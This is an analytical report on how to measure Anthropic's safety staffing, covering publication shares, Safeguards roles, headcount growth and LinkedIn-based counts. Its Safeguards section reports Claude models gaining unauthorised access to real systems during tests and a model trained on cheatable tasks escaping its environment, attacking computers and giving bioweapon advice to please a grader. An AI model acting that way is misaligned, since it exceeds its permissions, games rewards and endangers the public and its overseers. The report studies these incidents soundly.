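Outsiders can count a lab's research posts more easily than its researchers, and can track how the posts change over time. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles and dates of 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025. For comparison, Finke also collected 59 OpenAI posts, going back to 2016, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

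Finke then gave each title to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, and asked how likely the post was to be about safety, AI capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the probability of safety to yes or no, so a post at 60% counted fully as safety and one at 40% did not count. A statistical model fitted to each company's results estimated how the chance that a new post was about safety had changed over time, with 90% confidence intervals.

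The estimate for Anthropic fell, while OpenAI's share rose. Finke called Anthropic's decline very robust and the biggest surprise in the data, and concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from what it published around 2023. Finke thought people might rank the two companies equally on recent output alone. The confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke warned from the start that the variable, though measured accurately, might have little to do with the real question.

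One reader pointed out that Anthropic's alignment team publishes many of its posts only on its own blog, which Finke's program had not searched. The missing posts all come from a safety team, so the study must have underestimated Anthropic's share. If most of them are recent, their absence could also explain some or all of the decline. Finke agreed and planned a second version that would include the blog.

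Another reader thought that no public data could answer the question, because AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke replied that one would expect successful results to appear after about six months. The reader disagreed, and Anthropic's website supports that objection. The company sorts its research posts under seven teams: alignment, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, societal impacts, economics, engineering and science. None of these teams has training more capable models as its stated job, although that is one of the main things Anthropic does.

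The safety teams' share of posts on that page would be a misleading estimate of their share of staff. In late 2026 Anthropic listed 51 posts for alignment, 38 for the Frontier Red Team and 35 for interpretability, out of 221 for all seven teams. If no post appears under two teams, the three safety teams produced 56% of them. The same share of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September 2026 would be nearly 3,000 people, about as many as the company's entire technical staff.

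Safety's share of publications can also change while its share of staff stays the same. Suppose the hypothetical company's 90 safety staff remain 9% of employees and publish 20 posts every year. In one year the rest of the company publishes 5, so safety accounts for 80% of posts. The next year the product teams start their own blog, which adds 15 posts to the other 5, and safety's share falls to 50%. Finke suggested the same explanation for Anthropic, that the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may simply have started to publish more.

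A short note by one researcher also counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year. Finke proposed using research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by number of authors. That would come closer to counting people, but it would also include the outside co-authors, fellows and one-time contributors who make author lists hard to use.

If the share of safety posts still fell after counting the alignment blog, it would show that Anthropic was presenting itself to the public less as a safety laboratory than before. The figures below are the best available for the size of each team.

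| Team | Best figure | Date | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment science | None found | None | No public headcount |
| Interpretability | None found | None | No public headcount |
| Alignment science and interpretability together | About 40 full-time equivalents | September 2025 | Weak: one person's judgment from published research, probably too low, and possibly without most of the alignment team |
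| Frontier Red Team | About 15 researchers | Undated, probably after December 2024, when it had 11 people | Fair: 1440 repeats Fortune's figure, and the earlier 11 comes from a summary of Schechner's article |
| Societal impacts | 9 people | December 2025 | Good: The Verge interviewed the team's leader, but the team may have changed since |

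## Whether staff who protect the product should count as safety staff

That table leaves out Safeguards because its size, like that of the alignment team, does not seem to be public. Counting Safeguards as safety staff could still raise the safety share a lot. In the invented company of 1,000 people, a similar function would have roughly 65 people, 30 who build misuse defences and 35 who enforce the usage policy, compared with 40 alignment and interpretability researchers.

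### What Safeguards staff do

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its Safeguards team includes experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Some of them write the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, and ask outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to look for gaps in it. Before the 2024 US election, staff worked with outside specialists to examine when Claude might give voters outdated information, and Anthropic added a banner that sent voters to a reliable source.

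Safeguards staff also work with the people who train Claude. They pass on advice from ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, about how to answer users who mention self-harm, so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to talk to them. They test whether a new model follows the usage policy and treats opposing political views alike before it is released. They work with government and industry partners to test how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.

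Once customers are using the model, classifiers do much of the work of protecting the product. These are versions of Claude that each check conversations for one type of violation, such as an attempt to write malware. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, or stop Claude from answering. Staff investigate patterns across many conversations, warn or ban customers, and block fraudulent sign-ups. Other analysts follow hacker forums and social media to find misuse that the classifiers miss. Any company that bans accounts also has to answer customers who say they were banned by mistake.

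Dave Orr is head of safeguards, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised a TIME investigation of Anthropic. He compared the company's situation to driving down a cliff road, where a mistake is fatal, at 75 instead of 25.

Anthropic advertises varied jobs in this area. In July 2026 it was looking for specialists in nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud, according to *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. An earlier recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, invited people with a strong machine learning background, with or without safety experience, to build defences against dangerous uses of Claude. It also mentioned other Safeguards jobs and nontechnical safety roles.

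### Three groups of role

These jobs fall into three groups, which differ in whom the work protects.

| Group | Typical work | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe defence | Blocking help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks | The public, against rare but enormous harm |
| Trust and safety | Dealing with scams, spam, child abuse material and self-harm | Users and the people they might hurt |
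| Revenue protection | Stopping fake accounts, resale of access and copying by rivals | Anthropic's income and its lead over competitors |

Job titles don't always show which group someone belongs in. A financial fraud specialist does trust and safety work when stopping criminals from using Claude to trick pensioners out of their savings, but revenue protection when stopping people from paying for Claude with stolen cards.

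Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that an amended filing repeated the estimate and put revenue for those months at $33.242 billion. Those customers therefore paid Anthropic about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, which gives an idea of how much money is at stake in enforcement.

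Many of the violations seem to have been commercial. Mint reports that the figure probably includes other AI companies that trained models on Claude's answers. *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a report in the Russian trade publication Sostav based on the newspaper Vedomosti, mentions unauthorised resale and use in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, including Russia. Owners of Russian accounts faced mass bans in October. The filing covers breaches of both the usage policy and the commercial terms, so some of the money may also have come from scammers or more harmful users, but reports on the filing give no breakdown.

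Anthropic would have good reason to ban many of these customers even if it cared nothing about safety. A reseller may take customers who would have paid Anthropic directly, and a rival that trains on Claude's answers can sell a cheaper imitation. But the banned customers were also paying, and Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and make its results less predictable. It had expanded its detection systems in August and September, shortly before it filed to sell shares to the public, when strong sales would have been especially useful. The expansion is hard to explain as a way to raise revenue quickly, but it makes sense for a company protecting its long-term position or trying to comply with the law.

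Anthropic could also argue that stopping imitators is safety work, because a rival might copy Claude's abilities without its protections. This argument has some merit, but almost any company could use it to describe defending its market as safety work.

### The arguments for and against counting them

The best reason to count Safeguards staff is that Anthropic's safety policy, the responsible scaling policy, depends on their defences. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, knew a great deal about biology and chemistry. It nevertheless rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed for its more capable models were:

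- classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive, which outsiders test for rewards;
- repairs when someone finds a jailbreak, and searches for jailbreaks that work on almost any request;
- checks on customers, such as researchers, who want an exemption from the classifiers;
- security controls that keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

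The company also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, which is close to what the alignment team does. Engineers, investigators and security staff handle the other defences. These defences would work just as well a week after Anthropic dismissed its interpretability team, but if it dismissed the people who maintain the classifiers, attackers would soon find a jailbreak that nobody repaired.

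Anthropic also treats this work as part of safety in its planning. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It defines safeguards as preventing dangerous use of the models, both through products and inside the company. Counting the staff who work in all four areas would give something close to the broad count.

Security staff also have a claim to count as safety staff. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A stolen model would be dangerous because the thief could run it without classifiers. Anthropic's models are also valuable property, so the delay served both safety and the business.

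One argument against counting Safeguards staff is that most of them don't study whether a model is aligned. The importance of that work became clear in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do. A mistake by an outside testing organisation had left them connected to the internet. With the safeguards off, much depended on how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic's preliminary view was that they had been reckless and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real.

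Anthropic wrote that containment and monitoring are critical, but "they don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". To investigate one possible cause, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better, as did the same model before this training. This experiment is alignment research, and a team could spend years banning fraudulent accounts without making the same findings.

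The two kinds of work are harder to separate than this comparison suggests. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Safeguards uses the same technique against customers. An engineer who builds such a classifier helps contain a misaligned model but does not help explain its behavior.

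The second objection is that a company needs more enforcement staff as it gains customers, whether or not it becomes more committed to safety. A firm with ten times as many users will have more scammers among them. If every fraud analyst counts as safety staff, the firm's safety share can rise just because it gained customers.

### Three jobs tested

Anthropic's safety policy clearly depends on the engineers who build the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. The number of these engineers doesn't have to rise with sales, since one classifier can check millions of conversations. Anthropic says its classifiers must be able to process trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. New kinds of attack probably create more work for these engineers than new customers do. They don't study alignment, though, and their classifiers would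 still be useful if Claude had excellent values, because a jailbreak can trick a well-meaning model. They therefore belong in the middle count but not the narrow one.

An analyst who reviews reports of child abuse material is harder to classify. Anthropic's risk report concentrates on catastrophes, and the company notes there that its Safeguards and security teams also address other concerns. The company could run its defences against weapons without this analyst, and it will need more analysts as it gains users, which both favour leaving the job out of the middle count. But the analyst prevents terrible harm to children, and it would be strange to call that unrelated to safety. The job belongs in the broad count, provided that readers know a social network of similar size would employ people to do the same thing.

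The third job is investigating resold accounts. Anthropic's safety policy depends only indirectly on this work, which grows with sales. Resale presumably breaks the commercial terms rather than the usage policy, so a strict reading of the broad count would exclude the investigator. But people who resell access and people who want a weapon may both evade bans by returning under new names. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned about such replacement accounts. An investigator who spends a fifth of their time on dangerous users could reasonably count as a fifth of a safety employee, but outsiders can't tell how the time is divided.

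Most people would probably accept the first job as safety work and reject the third. The main disagreement about the broad count is over the second, which may occupy many staff at a company with many customers.

### The engineers who moved to security

A count of safety staff can change quickly. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its protection, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-funded attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers who had been training models moved to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

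The 150 engineers equaled 2.8% of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, and presumably a larger share of its workforce in April. In the invented company, 2.8% is 28 people. If all of them count as safety staff, the broad count rises from 180 to 208 on the day they move, and the share rises from 18% to about 21%. The narrow count stays at 40 people, or 4%, because the move doesn't change who does alignment or interpretability research.

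Even the increase in the broad count is uncertain. Security belongs in that count, but reliability engineers mostly keep a service running, as they would at a video streaming company. Privacy work may or may not qualify as compliance. Anthropic didn't say how the 150 were divided among the three. If a third of the invented company's 28 engineers went to security, about nine would join the broad count and the share would be 19%.

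The transfer was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer. Anthropic published its account on 31 August, so a reader who added 150 people to the safety staff in September would have counted many who had already gone back to building products. Measuring working time over the whole year avoids this mistake. If the invented company's 28 engineers each spent three months on the effort, they contributed the equivalent of seven full-time employees for the year, which adds 0.7 percentage points to the broad share instead of 2.8.

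The effort was more than a public relations exercise. Its results included fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights and customer data, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. A measure of safety staffing that ignored these improvements entirely would be incomplete.

A count can also understate safety work, as another effort that April shows. For about a month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards for good results. It asked the employees responsible for the tasks to test and repair them, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as rewarding cheating. Anthropic believes that its work against cheating that spring is a major reason why its released models are unlikely to seek rewards in more dangerous ways. Many of the people who fixed the tasks were presumably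 ordinary members of the teams that train Claude. All three counts leave them out, though their work probably did more for alignment than the product engineers' did.

### When enforcement grows with sales

The transfer changed the broad count for a few months, but growth in Safeguards could hide a decline in research's share of staff for years. Suppose the invented company's revenue rises from $1 billion to $2.7 billion while its staff doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. Safeguards (the people who build misuse defences and those who enforce the policy) grows at the same rate as revenue. Security, safety policy and compliance double with the workforce. Alignment, interpretability and capability testing grow by only a quarter, perhaps because experienced researchers are hard to hire.

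| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 40 | 50 |
| Capability testing | 20 | 25 |
| Misuse defences | 30 | 81 |
| Usage-policy enforcement | 35 | 94 |
| Security, safety policy and compliance | 55 | 110 |
| All staff | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Narrow share | 4% | 2.5% |
| Middle share | 9% | 7.8% |
| Broad share | 18% | 18% |

The company could truthfully announce that the share of its staff working on safety had held steady at 18% while it doubled in size, even though the share who were alignment or interpretability researchers had fallen from 4% to 2.5%. Of the 180 people added to the broad count, 110 would have joined Safeguards and 10 would be alignment or interpretability researchers.

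One reply is that the danger grows with sales too. The more people use Claude, the more likely it is that one of them wants to make a weapon, so a company that stopped hiring investigators while its customers multiplied would become less safe. This is a good reason to hire the 110, but it doesn't make the broad share a good measure of commitment, since the company may only be keeping the risk from each customer the same.

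Another reply is that enforcement doesn't have to grow as fast as revenue, because software does much of the checking. Anthropic's growth supports this. Mint reports that the company's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. If Safeguards had grown as fast as revenue, its share of staff would have risen almost fivefold. In the invented company, that would take Safeguards from 6.5% of employees to about 31%, which is hard to believe when the company was also hiring so many salespeople. Revenue can also rise because existing business customers use Claude more, which needn't bring in more scammers. So Anthropic's enforcement staff have probably grown much more slowly than its revenue. They may still have grown faster than the alignment team, which would be enough to produce the pattern in the table.

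Leaving Safeguards out would keep the safety share from being inflated, but it would also exclude the people the defences against biological weapons depend on. Publishing a separate number for each type of role would be better. Anthropic would have to decide how to count an analyst who traces a rival's fake accounts one week and a would-be bomb maker's the next, but even a rough split of that person's time between two types would mislead readers less than a single total does.

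## Anthropic's total headcount and how its growth changes the share

The share of staff working on safety depends on Anthropic's total headcount as well as on who counts as safety staff. Anthropic had more than 100 times as many employees in September 2026 as in April 2022, so if its safety team had only doubled in that time, the team's share of staff would have fallen by more than 98%.

### From 40 people to 5,300

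Anthropic described a team of around 40 in April 2022, when it announced a $580 million funding round, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year.

Fortune (2025) puts the total at around 500 in late 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Pasricha's 300 unless one of them counted people the other left out. Dario Amodei's account supports the lower number. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, cites him as saying in November 2024 that staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in under a year, and that Anthropic had then slowed its hiring. If Anthropic had employed 500 people in late 2023, it would not have had 300 a few months later.

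The most reliable figures come from the prospectus, because a company can face legal action over false statements in a filing to investors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites two totals from it, about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The first is close to Amodei's figure of 950. The article also reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

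That calculated figure helps settle another disagreement, between two articles from the first week of December 2025. Fortune gave Anthropic's headcount as about 2,300, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* gave 3,000. Growth at a steady rate from 1,960 to 5,300 over the year would have put headcount at about 2,300 at the start of December, so Fortune's figure is probably right.

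| Date | Total staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | About 40 | Anthropic's announcement, via Financial Express |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | Prospectus, via IBTimes UK |
| September 2025 | About 1,960 | Calculated from the growth rate in IBTimes UK |
| Early December 2025 | About 2,300 | Fortune |
| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Prospectus, via IBTimes UK |

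The slowdown Amodei described did not last. Anthropic's staff roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2025 and was 2.7 times as large a year later.

### Filed totals and profile-based totals

Before the filing, outsiders often had to rely on headcount estimates that companies made from public career profiles. Revelio Labs, which publishes a quarterly series for Anthropic, estimates 1,341 employees for the fourth quarter of 2024, 43% above the 940 in the prospectus.

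The gap goes back further, to at least the end of 2022. Revelio Labs says Anthropic added 282 people during 2023 and ended the year with 729, which implies 447 at the end of 2022. Pasricha's figure for about the same date is 85. The table compares the two kinds of total at four dates. The June 2026 figure in the second column assumes steady growth over the year to September.

| Date | Filed or reported staff | Revelio Labs | Difference |
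|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 85 | 447 | 362 (426%) |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 1,341 | 401 (43%) |
| September 2025 | About 1,960 | 2,467 | About 500 (26%) |
| June 2026 | About 4,130 | 4,747 | About 600 (15%) |

The excess stayed at a few hundred people while the real workforce grew almost 50-fold. Firms that sell this kind of data may scale up their counts to account for employees without profiles, but a scaling error would have grown in proportion to the company.

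Profiles that former employees never updated can't explain most of the excess either. At the end of 2022, Anthropic was less than two years old and had 85 employees, so it could not have had 362 former employees.

Contractors are a better explanation. Anthropic's privacy notice for job applicants treats employees and contractors as separate classes of worker. Someone who works for Anthropic through an agency may name the company on a profile without being one of the 5,300. Anthropic's fellows, who are on temporary contracts, may do the same.

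Some of the people in the series may have no real connection with Anthropic. Revelio Labs counts 133 Anthropic employees in Sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, compared with 109 in Western Europe. It counts another 279 in South Asia, Southeast Asia and North Africa, with median salaries between $15,000 and $23,000. The salaries are presumably estimates based on local pay, so they don't prove that these people work for someone else. But if most of the 412 people in these four regions were freelancers or had listed the wrong employer, they would account for much of the excess in June 2026.

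The profile-based count must also miss some employees, such as people without a public profile and new hires who haven't updated theirs. The number of wrong profiles could therefore be larger than the difference between the totals.

Revelio Labs' inflated total makes the safety share look smaller. A hypothetical 85 safety staff at the end of 2024 would be 9.0% of the 940 employees in the filing but 6.3% of the 1,341 in Revelio's series. The series also understates growth, because a few hundred extra people increase a small total by a larger percentage than a large one. It shows the workforce growing to 3.5 times its size between the end of 2024 and June 2026, compared with about 4.4 times in the filed figures.

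Revelio Labs' page lists 3,134 Anthropic employees for 2025 and 4,747 for 2026, and gives the increase as 146%. That percentage compares June 2026 with June 2025, when Revelio counted 1,929 employees. The increase from the end of 2025 is 51%.

### What kinds of people joined

Wilmers and three colleagues had access to Anthropic's internal employment records for their study, which found that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of staff in about a year. Two of the four are economists at Anthropic, Wilmers is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Catipon works at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*.

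Combining these percentages with the filed totals gives only a rough estimate of how many people joined each side of the company, because the dates don't match exactly. Technical staff would have grown from about 1,200 to 2,970, or 2.5 times, and other staff from about 760 to 2,330, or three times. Anthropic therefore added more technical staff than other staff over the year, even though the technical share of the company fell.

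Anthropic hired more experienced technical employees than before. The study's web page lists the smaller share of junior technical positions as a key finding, and news reports give the figures. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* dates both changes to between early 2025 and mid-2026. About a third of machine learning managers told the researchers they were hiring less because of AI.

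If the safety teams followed the same pattern, they would have had to grow by hiring experienced researchers, who are scarce. They could still bring in newcomers as fellows, but fellows would probably not be in the filed headcount, so the share of employees working on safety might not reflect some of the growth in safety research.

The key findings on the study's page don't include the technical share of staff, which comes from Financial Express, or the number of people in research or safety. Financial Express reports separate figures for the hours AI agents work in the research organisations, so Anthropic's records evidently distinguish research from other departments. But a research headcount would still include everyone who makes Claude more capable, along with those who work on safety.

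Teams also change size through internal transfers. According to the study, employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month in 2026 than in 2025. Some of that increase may come from April's temporary transfer of product engineers to security and related work. A safety team could gain or lose a good part of its staff through such transfers without any change in the company's total headcount.

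### How growth dilutes a safety share

The effect of growth on the share is easy to calculate:

new share = old share × (growth in safety staff ÷ growth in total staff)

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) describes the change from 940 to 5,300 employees as an increase of roughly 5.6 times. The workforce became about 5.6 times as large (5,300 divided by 940), which is an increase of about 460%.

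Anthropic had 5.6 times as many staff in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, so any group had to grow by the same factor to keep its share. If the safety staff only tripled, their share fell by 47%, whatever it was at the start. A share of 4%, based on a narrow count of safety staff, would have fallen to 2.1%, and a share of 18%, based on a broad count, would have fallen to 9.6%.

The next table shows the same calculation in numbers of people. It assumes that Anthropic had 85 safety staff at the end of 2024, all of them technical, which gives the same 9% as the invented company's middle count. It also assumes that 61% of employees were technical then, although the study's 61% is from a later date and nobody seems to have published the proportion for the end of 2024.

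| Total used | End of 2024 | September 2026, if safety staff tripled | Safety staff needed to keep the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 85 of 940 (9.0%) | 255 of 5,300 (4.8%) | 479 |
| Technical staff | 85 of 573 (14.8%) | 255 of 2,968 (8.6%) | 440 |

The safety share falls by 42% when the total includes only technical staff, only slightly less than the 47% fall when it includes all staff. Most of the fall in this example therefore comes from growth in the technical staff, not from hiring salespeople and accountants. The technical staff became more than five times as large, and most of the new engineers and researchers did not work on safety.

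This conclusion depends on 61% of employees having been technical at the end of 2024. If 70% had been, the technical staff would have become only 4.5 times as large, and safety's share of them would have fallen by a third. Growth in commercial departments would then explain more of the decline in safety's share of all staff.

Anthropic's hiring during the period is more informative than its final headcount. It added about 4,360 people, net of departures. Keeping the safety share at 9% would have meant adding 394 safety staff, or about 9 of every 100 extra employees. Tripling the safety group means adding 170, or about 4 of every 100.

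Only the Frontier Red Team has a published size from near the start of this period. It had 11 people in December 2024, or 1.2% of staff, and would have needed about 62 by September 2026 to keep that share. That is about four times the largest reported size, a later figure of about 15. Because that figure is undated, it is unclear how far the team fell short.

The only starting point for alignment and interpretability is the outside estimate of 40 full-time equivalents from September 2025. That is 2.0% of the roughly 1,960 employees Anthropic had that month. It is less than 0.8% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had a year later, but that share would be correct only if neither team had hired anyone in between. The two teams would have needed about 108 people to stay at 2.0%.

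Whether a smaller share of staff working on safety means less safety depends on what the safety work has to keep up with. If Anthropic's safety staff really did grow from 85 to 255, they could run many more experiments than before, and a new sales department would not reduce that capacity. A fall in their share of all staff would then mostly reflect the company's commercial growth.

A fall in safety's share of technical staff is more worrying. Engineers and researchers who make Claude more capable also create new behaviour for the safety staff to study, and they compete with the safety staff for computing power. If there were six technical employees for every safety researcher in one year and eleven in the next, as in the example, each safety researcher would have more to check. However, many technical employees may build ordinary software, such as billing systems, rather than work on the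 models. The best comparison would be with the people who train models, but Anthropic does not publish their number.

Hiring in proportion to revenue would have diluted the share of staff working on safety far more. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports from an amended filing that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Anthropic says its headcount grew more slowly than its revenue partly because employees use Claude.

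### Growth and the safety culture

At least 82% of the employees Anthropic had in September 2026 joined after the end of 2024, when it had only 940. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months and argues that this raises questions about the company's culture.

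The filed figures support his estimate. If it grew steadily, Anthropic would have passed 2,650 employees, half its September total, in mid-January 2026. So at the end of September, half the staff had been there for about eight and a half months or less, even if nobody had left. Departures would shorten the median tenure, because the replacements are newer still.

Nolan reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, citing three former employees and two people familiar with the company. They describe a change from a group of researchers concerned mainly with AI safety to a company of more than 5,000 people. Such a change was almost unavoidable with that much growth, since the 85 people who worked at Anthropic at the start of 2023 would be 1.6% of the staff even if all of them had stayed.

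Five sources are too few to show how widespread the concern is, and people who have left a company may be more critical than those who stayed. But they can compare the company at different sizes, which most current employees can't. Their account is about attitudes, so it could be true even if the safety team had grown as fast as the rest of the company.

A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remains true to its vision of AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center". In the reply Nolan quotes, the spokesperson gave no figure for safety staff and did not discuss how growth had affected them. Hours before the shares began trading, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq that the company differs from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture.

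Some evidence suggests that Anthropic tries to preserve that culture when it hires. Wilmers and colleagues analysed thousands of hiring assessments, and Financial Express reports that commitment to the company's mission had become more important when assessing non-technical candidates. Hiring these salespeople, accountants and recruiters changed the make-up of the staff. Customer orientation had also become more important, and it may conflict with commitment to the mission when a large customer wants something that the safety staff advise against.

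The assessments record what hiring managers wrote about candidates. An applicant can easily learn that Anthropic's managers value the mission and then speak warmly about it in an interview. A better test would be whether people hired in 2026 raise safety concerns as often as those hired in 2022 did at the same stage, but Anthropic has not published that comparison.

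## Counting safety staff from public profiles

The filed totals show how many people Anthropic employs, but not how many work on safety. The company doesn't publish that number, so some outsiders have tried to identify safety staff one by one. Many engineers and researchers describe their jobs on LinkedIn, and others appear on company websites or in news articles. A profile crawl collects this information and sorts the people by job.

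### The Glass.ai count

Parmy Olson wrote in a Bloomberg column on 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The AI companies had declined to give her any staffing figures, so she asked the London firm Glass.ai to investigate.

According to Mint, which carried the column in full, Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It looked for people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from damaging users' mental health. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also counted some people in less obvious positions:

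- people with generic job titles, such as "member of technical staff";
- safety fellows on temporary contracts;
- bug bounty participants, who earn rewards for finding flaws in a company's systems.

Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so the 373 made up at most 3.4% of the total. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, or nearly a third. Olson said the analysis probably missed some relevant staff at each company, because public data gives only a rough approximation.

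OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low and declined to give other figures. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI".

That reply differs from the claim that safety is everyone's responsibility. A "day job" is a person's main job, which is what an ordinary headcount counts, so Anthropic seems to accept that these people could be counted. Someone at the company must have had at least a rough idea of the real number to know that 119 was far too low. But the reply would be true whether the real number was 200 or 800. Anthropic gave the Future of Life Institute no number either, in its survey answers before and after the column.

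The count doesn't show whether Anthropic has a larger safety share than its rivals, because the column doesn't break down the 11,000 employees by company. If Anthropic accounted for 4,000 of them, its share was 3.0%, slightly below the 3.6% for the other three companies combined. If Glass.ai used an older total for Anthropic, such as the 2,300 that Fortune reported in December 2025, Anthropic's share was 5.2%, well above the others' 2.9%.

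Olson also cites Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page set of moral guidelines written mainly by one person, as a sign of how little the company spends on safety. But she also notes that about a dozen people at Google DeepMind, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that earned its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize, which weakens her argument. A small team can do important work, so 119 people might be enough or far too few, depending on what they have to do.

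### Missed people and wrong inclusions

A profile crawl misses some safety staff and wrongly includes some other people. At Anthropic, many of the misses come from a generic job title that all research and engineering hires share, according to *Join the team*, an earlier version of the company's careers page. A profile that gives only that title and the company's name doesn't show whether the person studies deception in language models or builds the billing system. A crawl also misses people without an up-to-date profile.

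A count based on public profiles can wrongly include people who aren't current employees. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, fellows may not be employees, and former employees may appear in old news articles. Mrinank Sharma, for example, led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February 2026, a few weeks before the column came out. A crawler that relied on articles from 2025 would have counted him as a current employee.

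Glass.ai used broad criteria, so it missed fewer safety staff but wrongly included more people. If it had counted only people with "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles, it would have made few wrong inclusions but found a much smaller share of the actual safety staff.

### What 1,680 résumés show

An analysis of 1,680 Anthropic engineers' résumés is the best evidence of how common the generic title is. BestHub, which republishes shortened versions of other articles, carries three accounts of it. Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* credits a researcher who posts as seb@hiiinternet. SuanNi's *Anthropic's Talent Profile* identifies the researcher as Seb, the talent lead at Fonzi AI, a recruiting business. AI Engineering's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* gives many of the same figures without naming anyone.

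The three accounts therefore count as only one source. That source has a commercial interest, since recruiters profit from advice about whom AI companies hire. Still, Seb has no obvious reason to misstate how many engineers share a job title, so the figure is usable as a rough estimate.

Seb collected all 5,306 LinkedIn profiles that listed Anthropic as the current employer, then kept the 1,680 that belonged to engineers. Roughly 1,340 of these engineers, about 80%, had the title "member of technical staff". The rest presumably include managers and people who describe their jobs in their own words.

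A profile crawl can also miss many technical staff. Machine Heart's figures run to June 2026, when Anthropic had about 4,130 employees if its filed headcount grew steadily. If 56% of them had technical jobs, as in the company's own records, there were about 2,300 technical staff, and Seb's 1,680 engineers are 73% of them. Some of the missing people may be researchers whom Seb left out on purpose, but others probably had profiles that didn't identify them as engineers. Safety staff are much harder to pick out, because a safety engineer's profile may look just like any other engineer's.

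Profiles also describe past jobs more than current ones. Seb extracted 7,986 job descriptions from the 1,680 résumés, or nearly five per person. An engineer who spent ten years running databases at Google and now builds tools for interpretability research would look like a database specialist.

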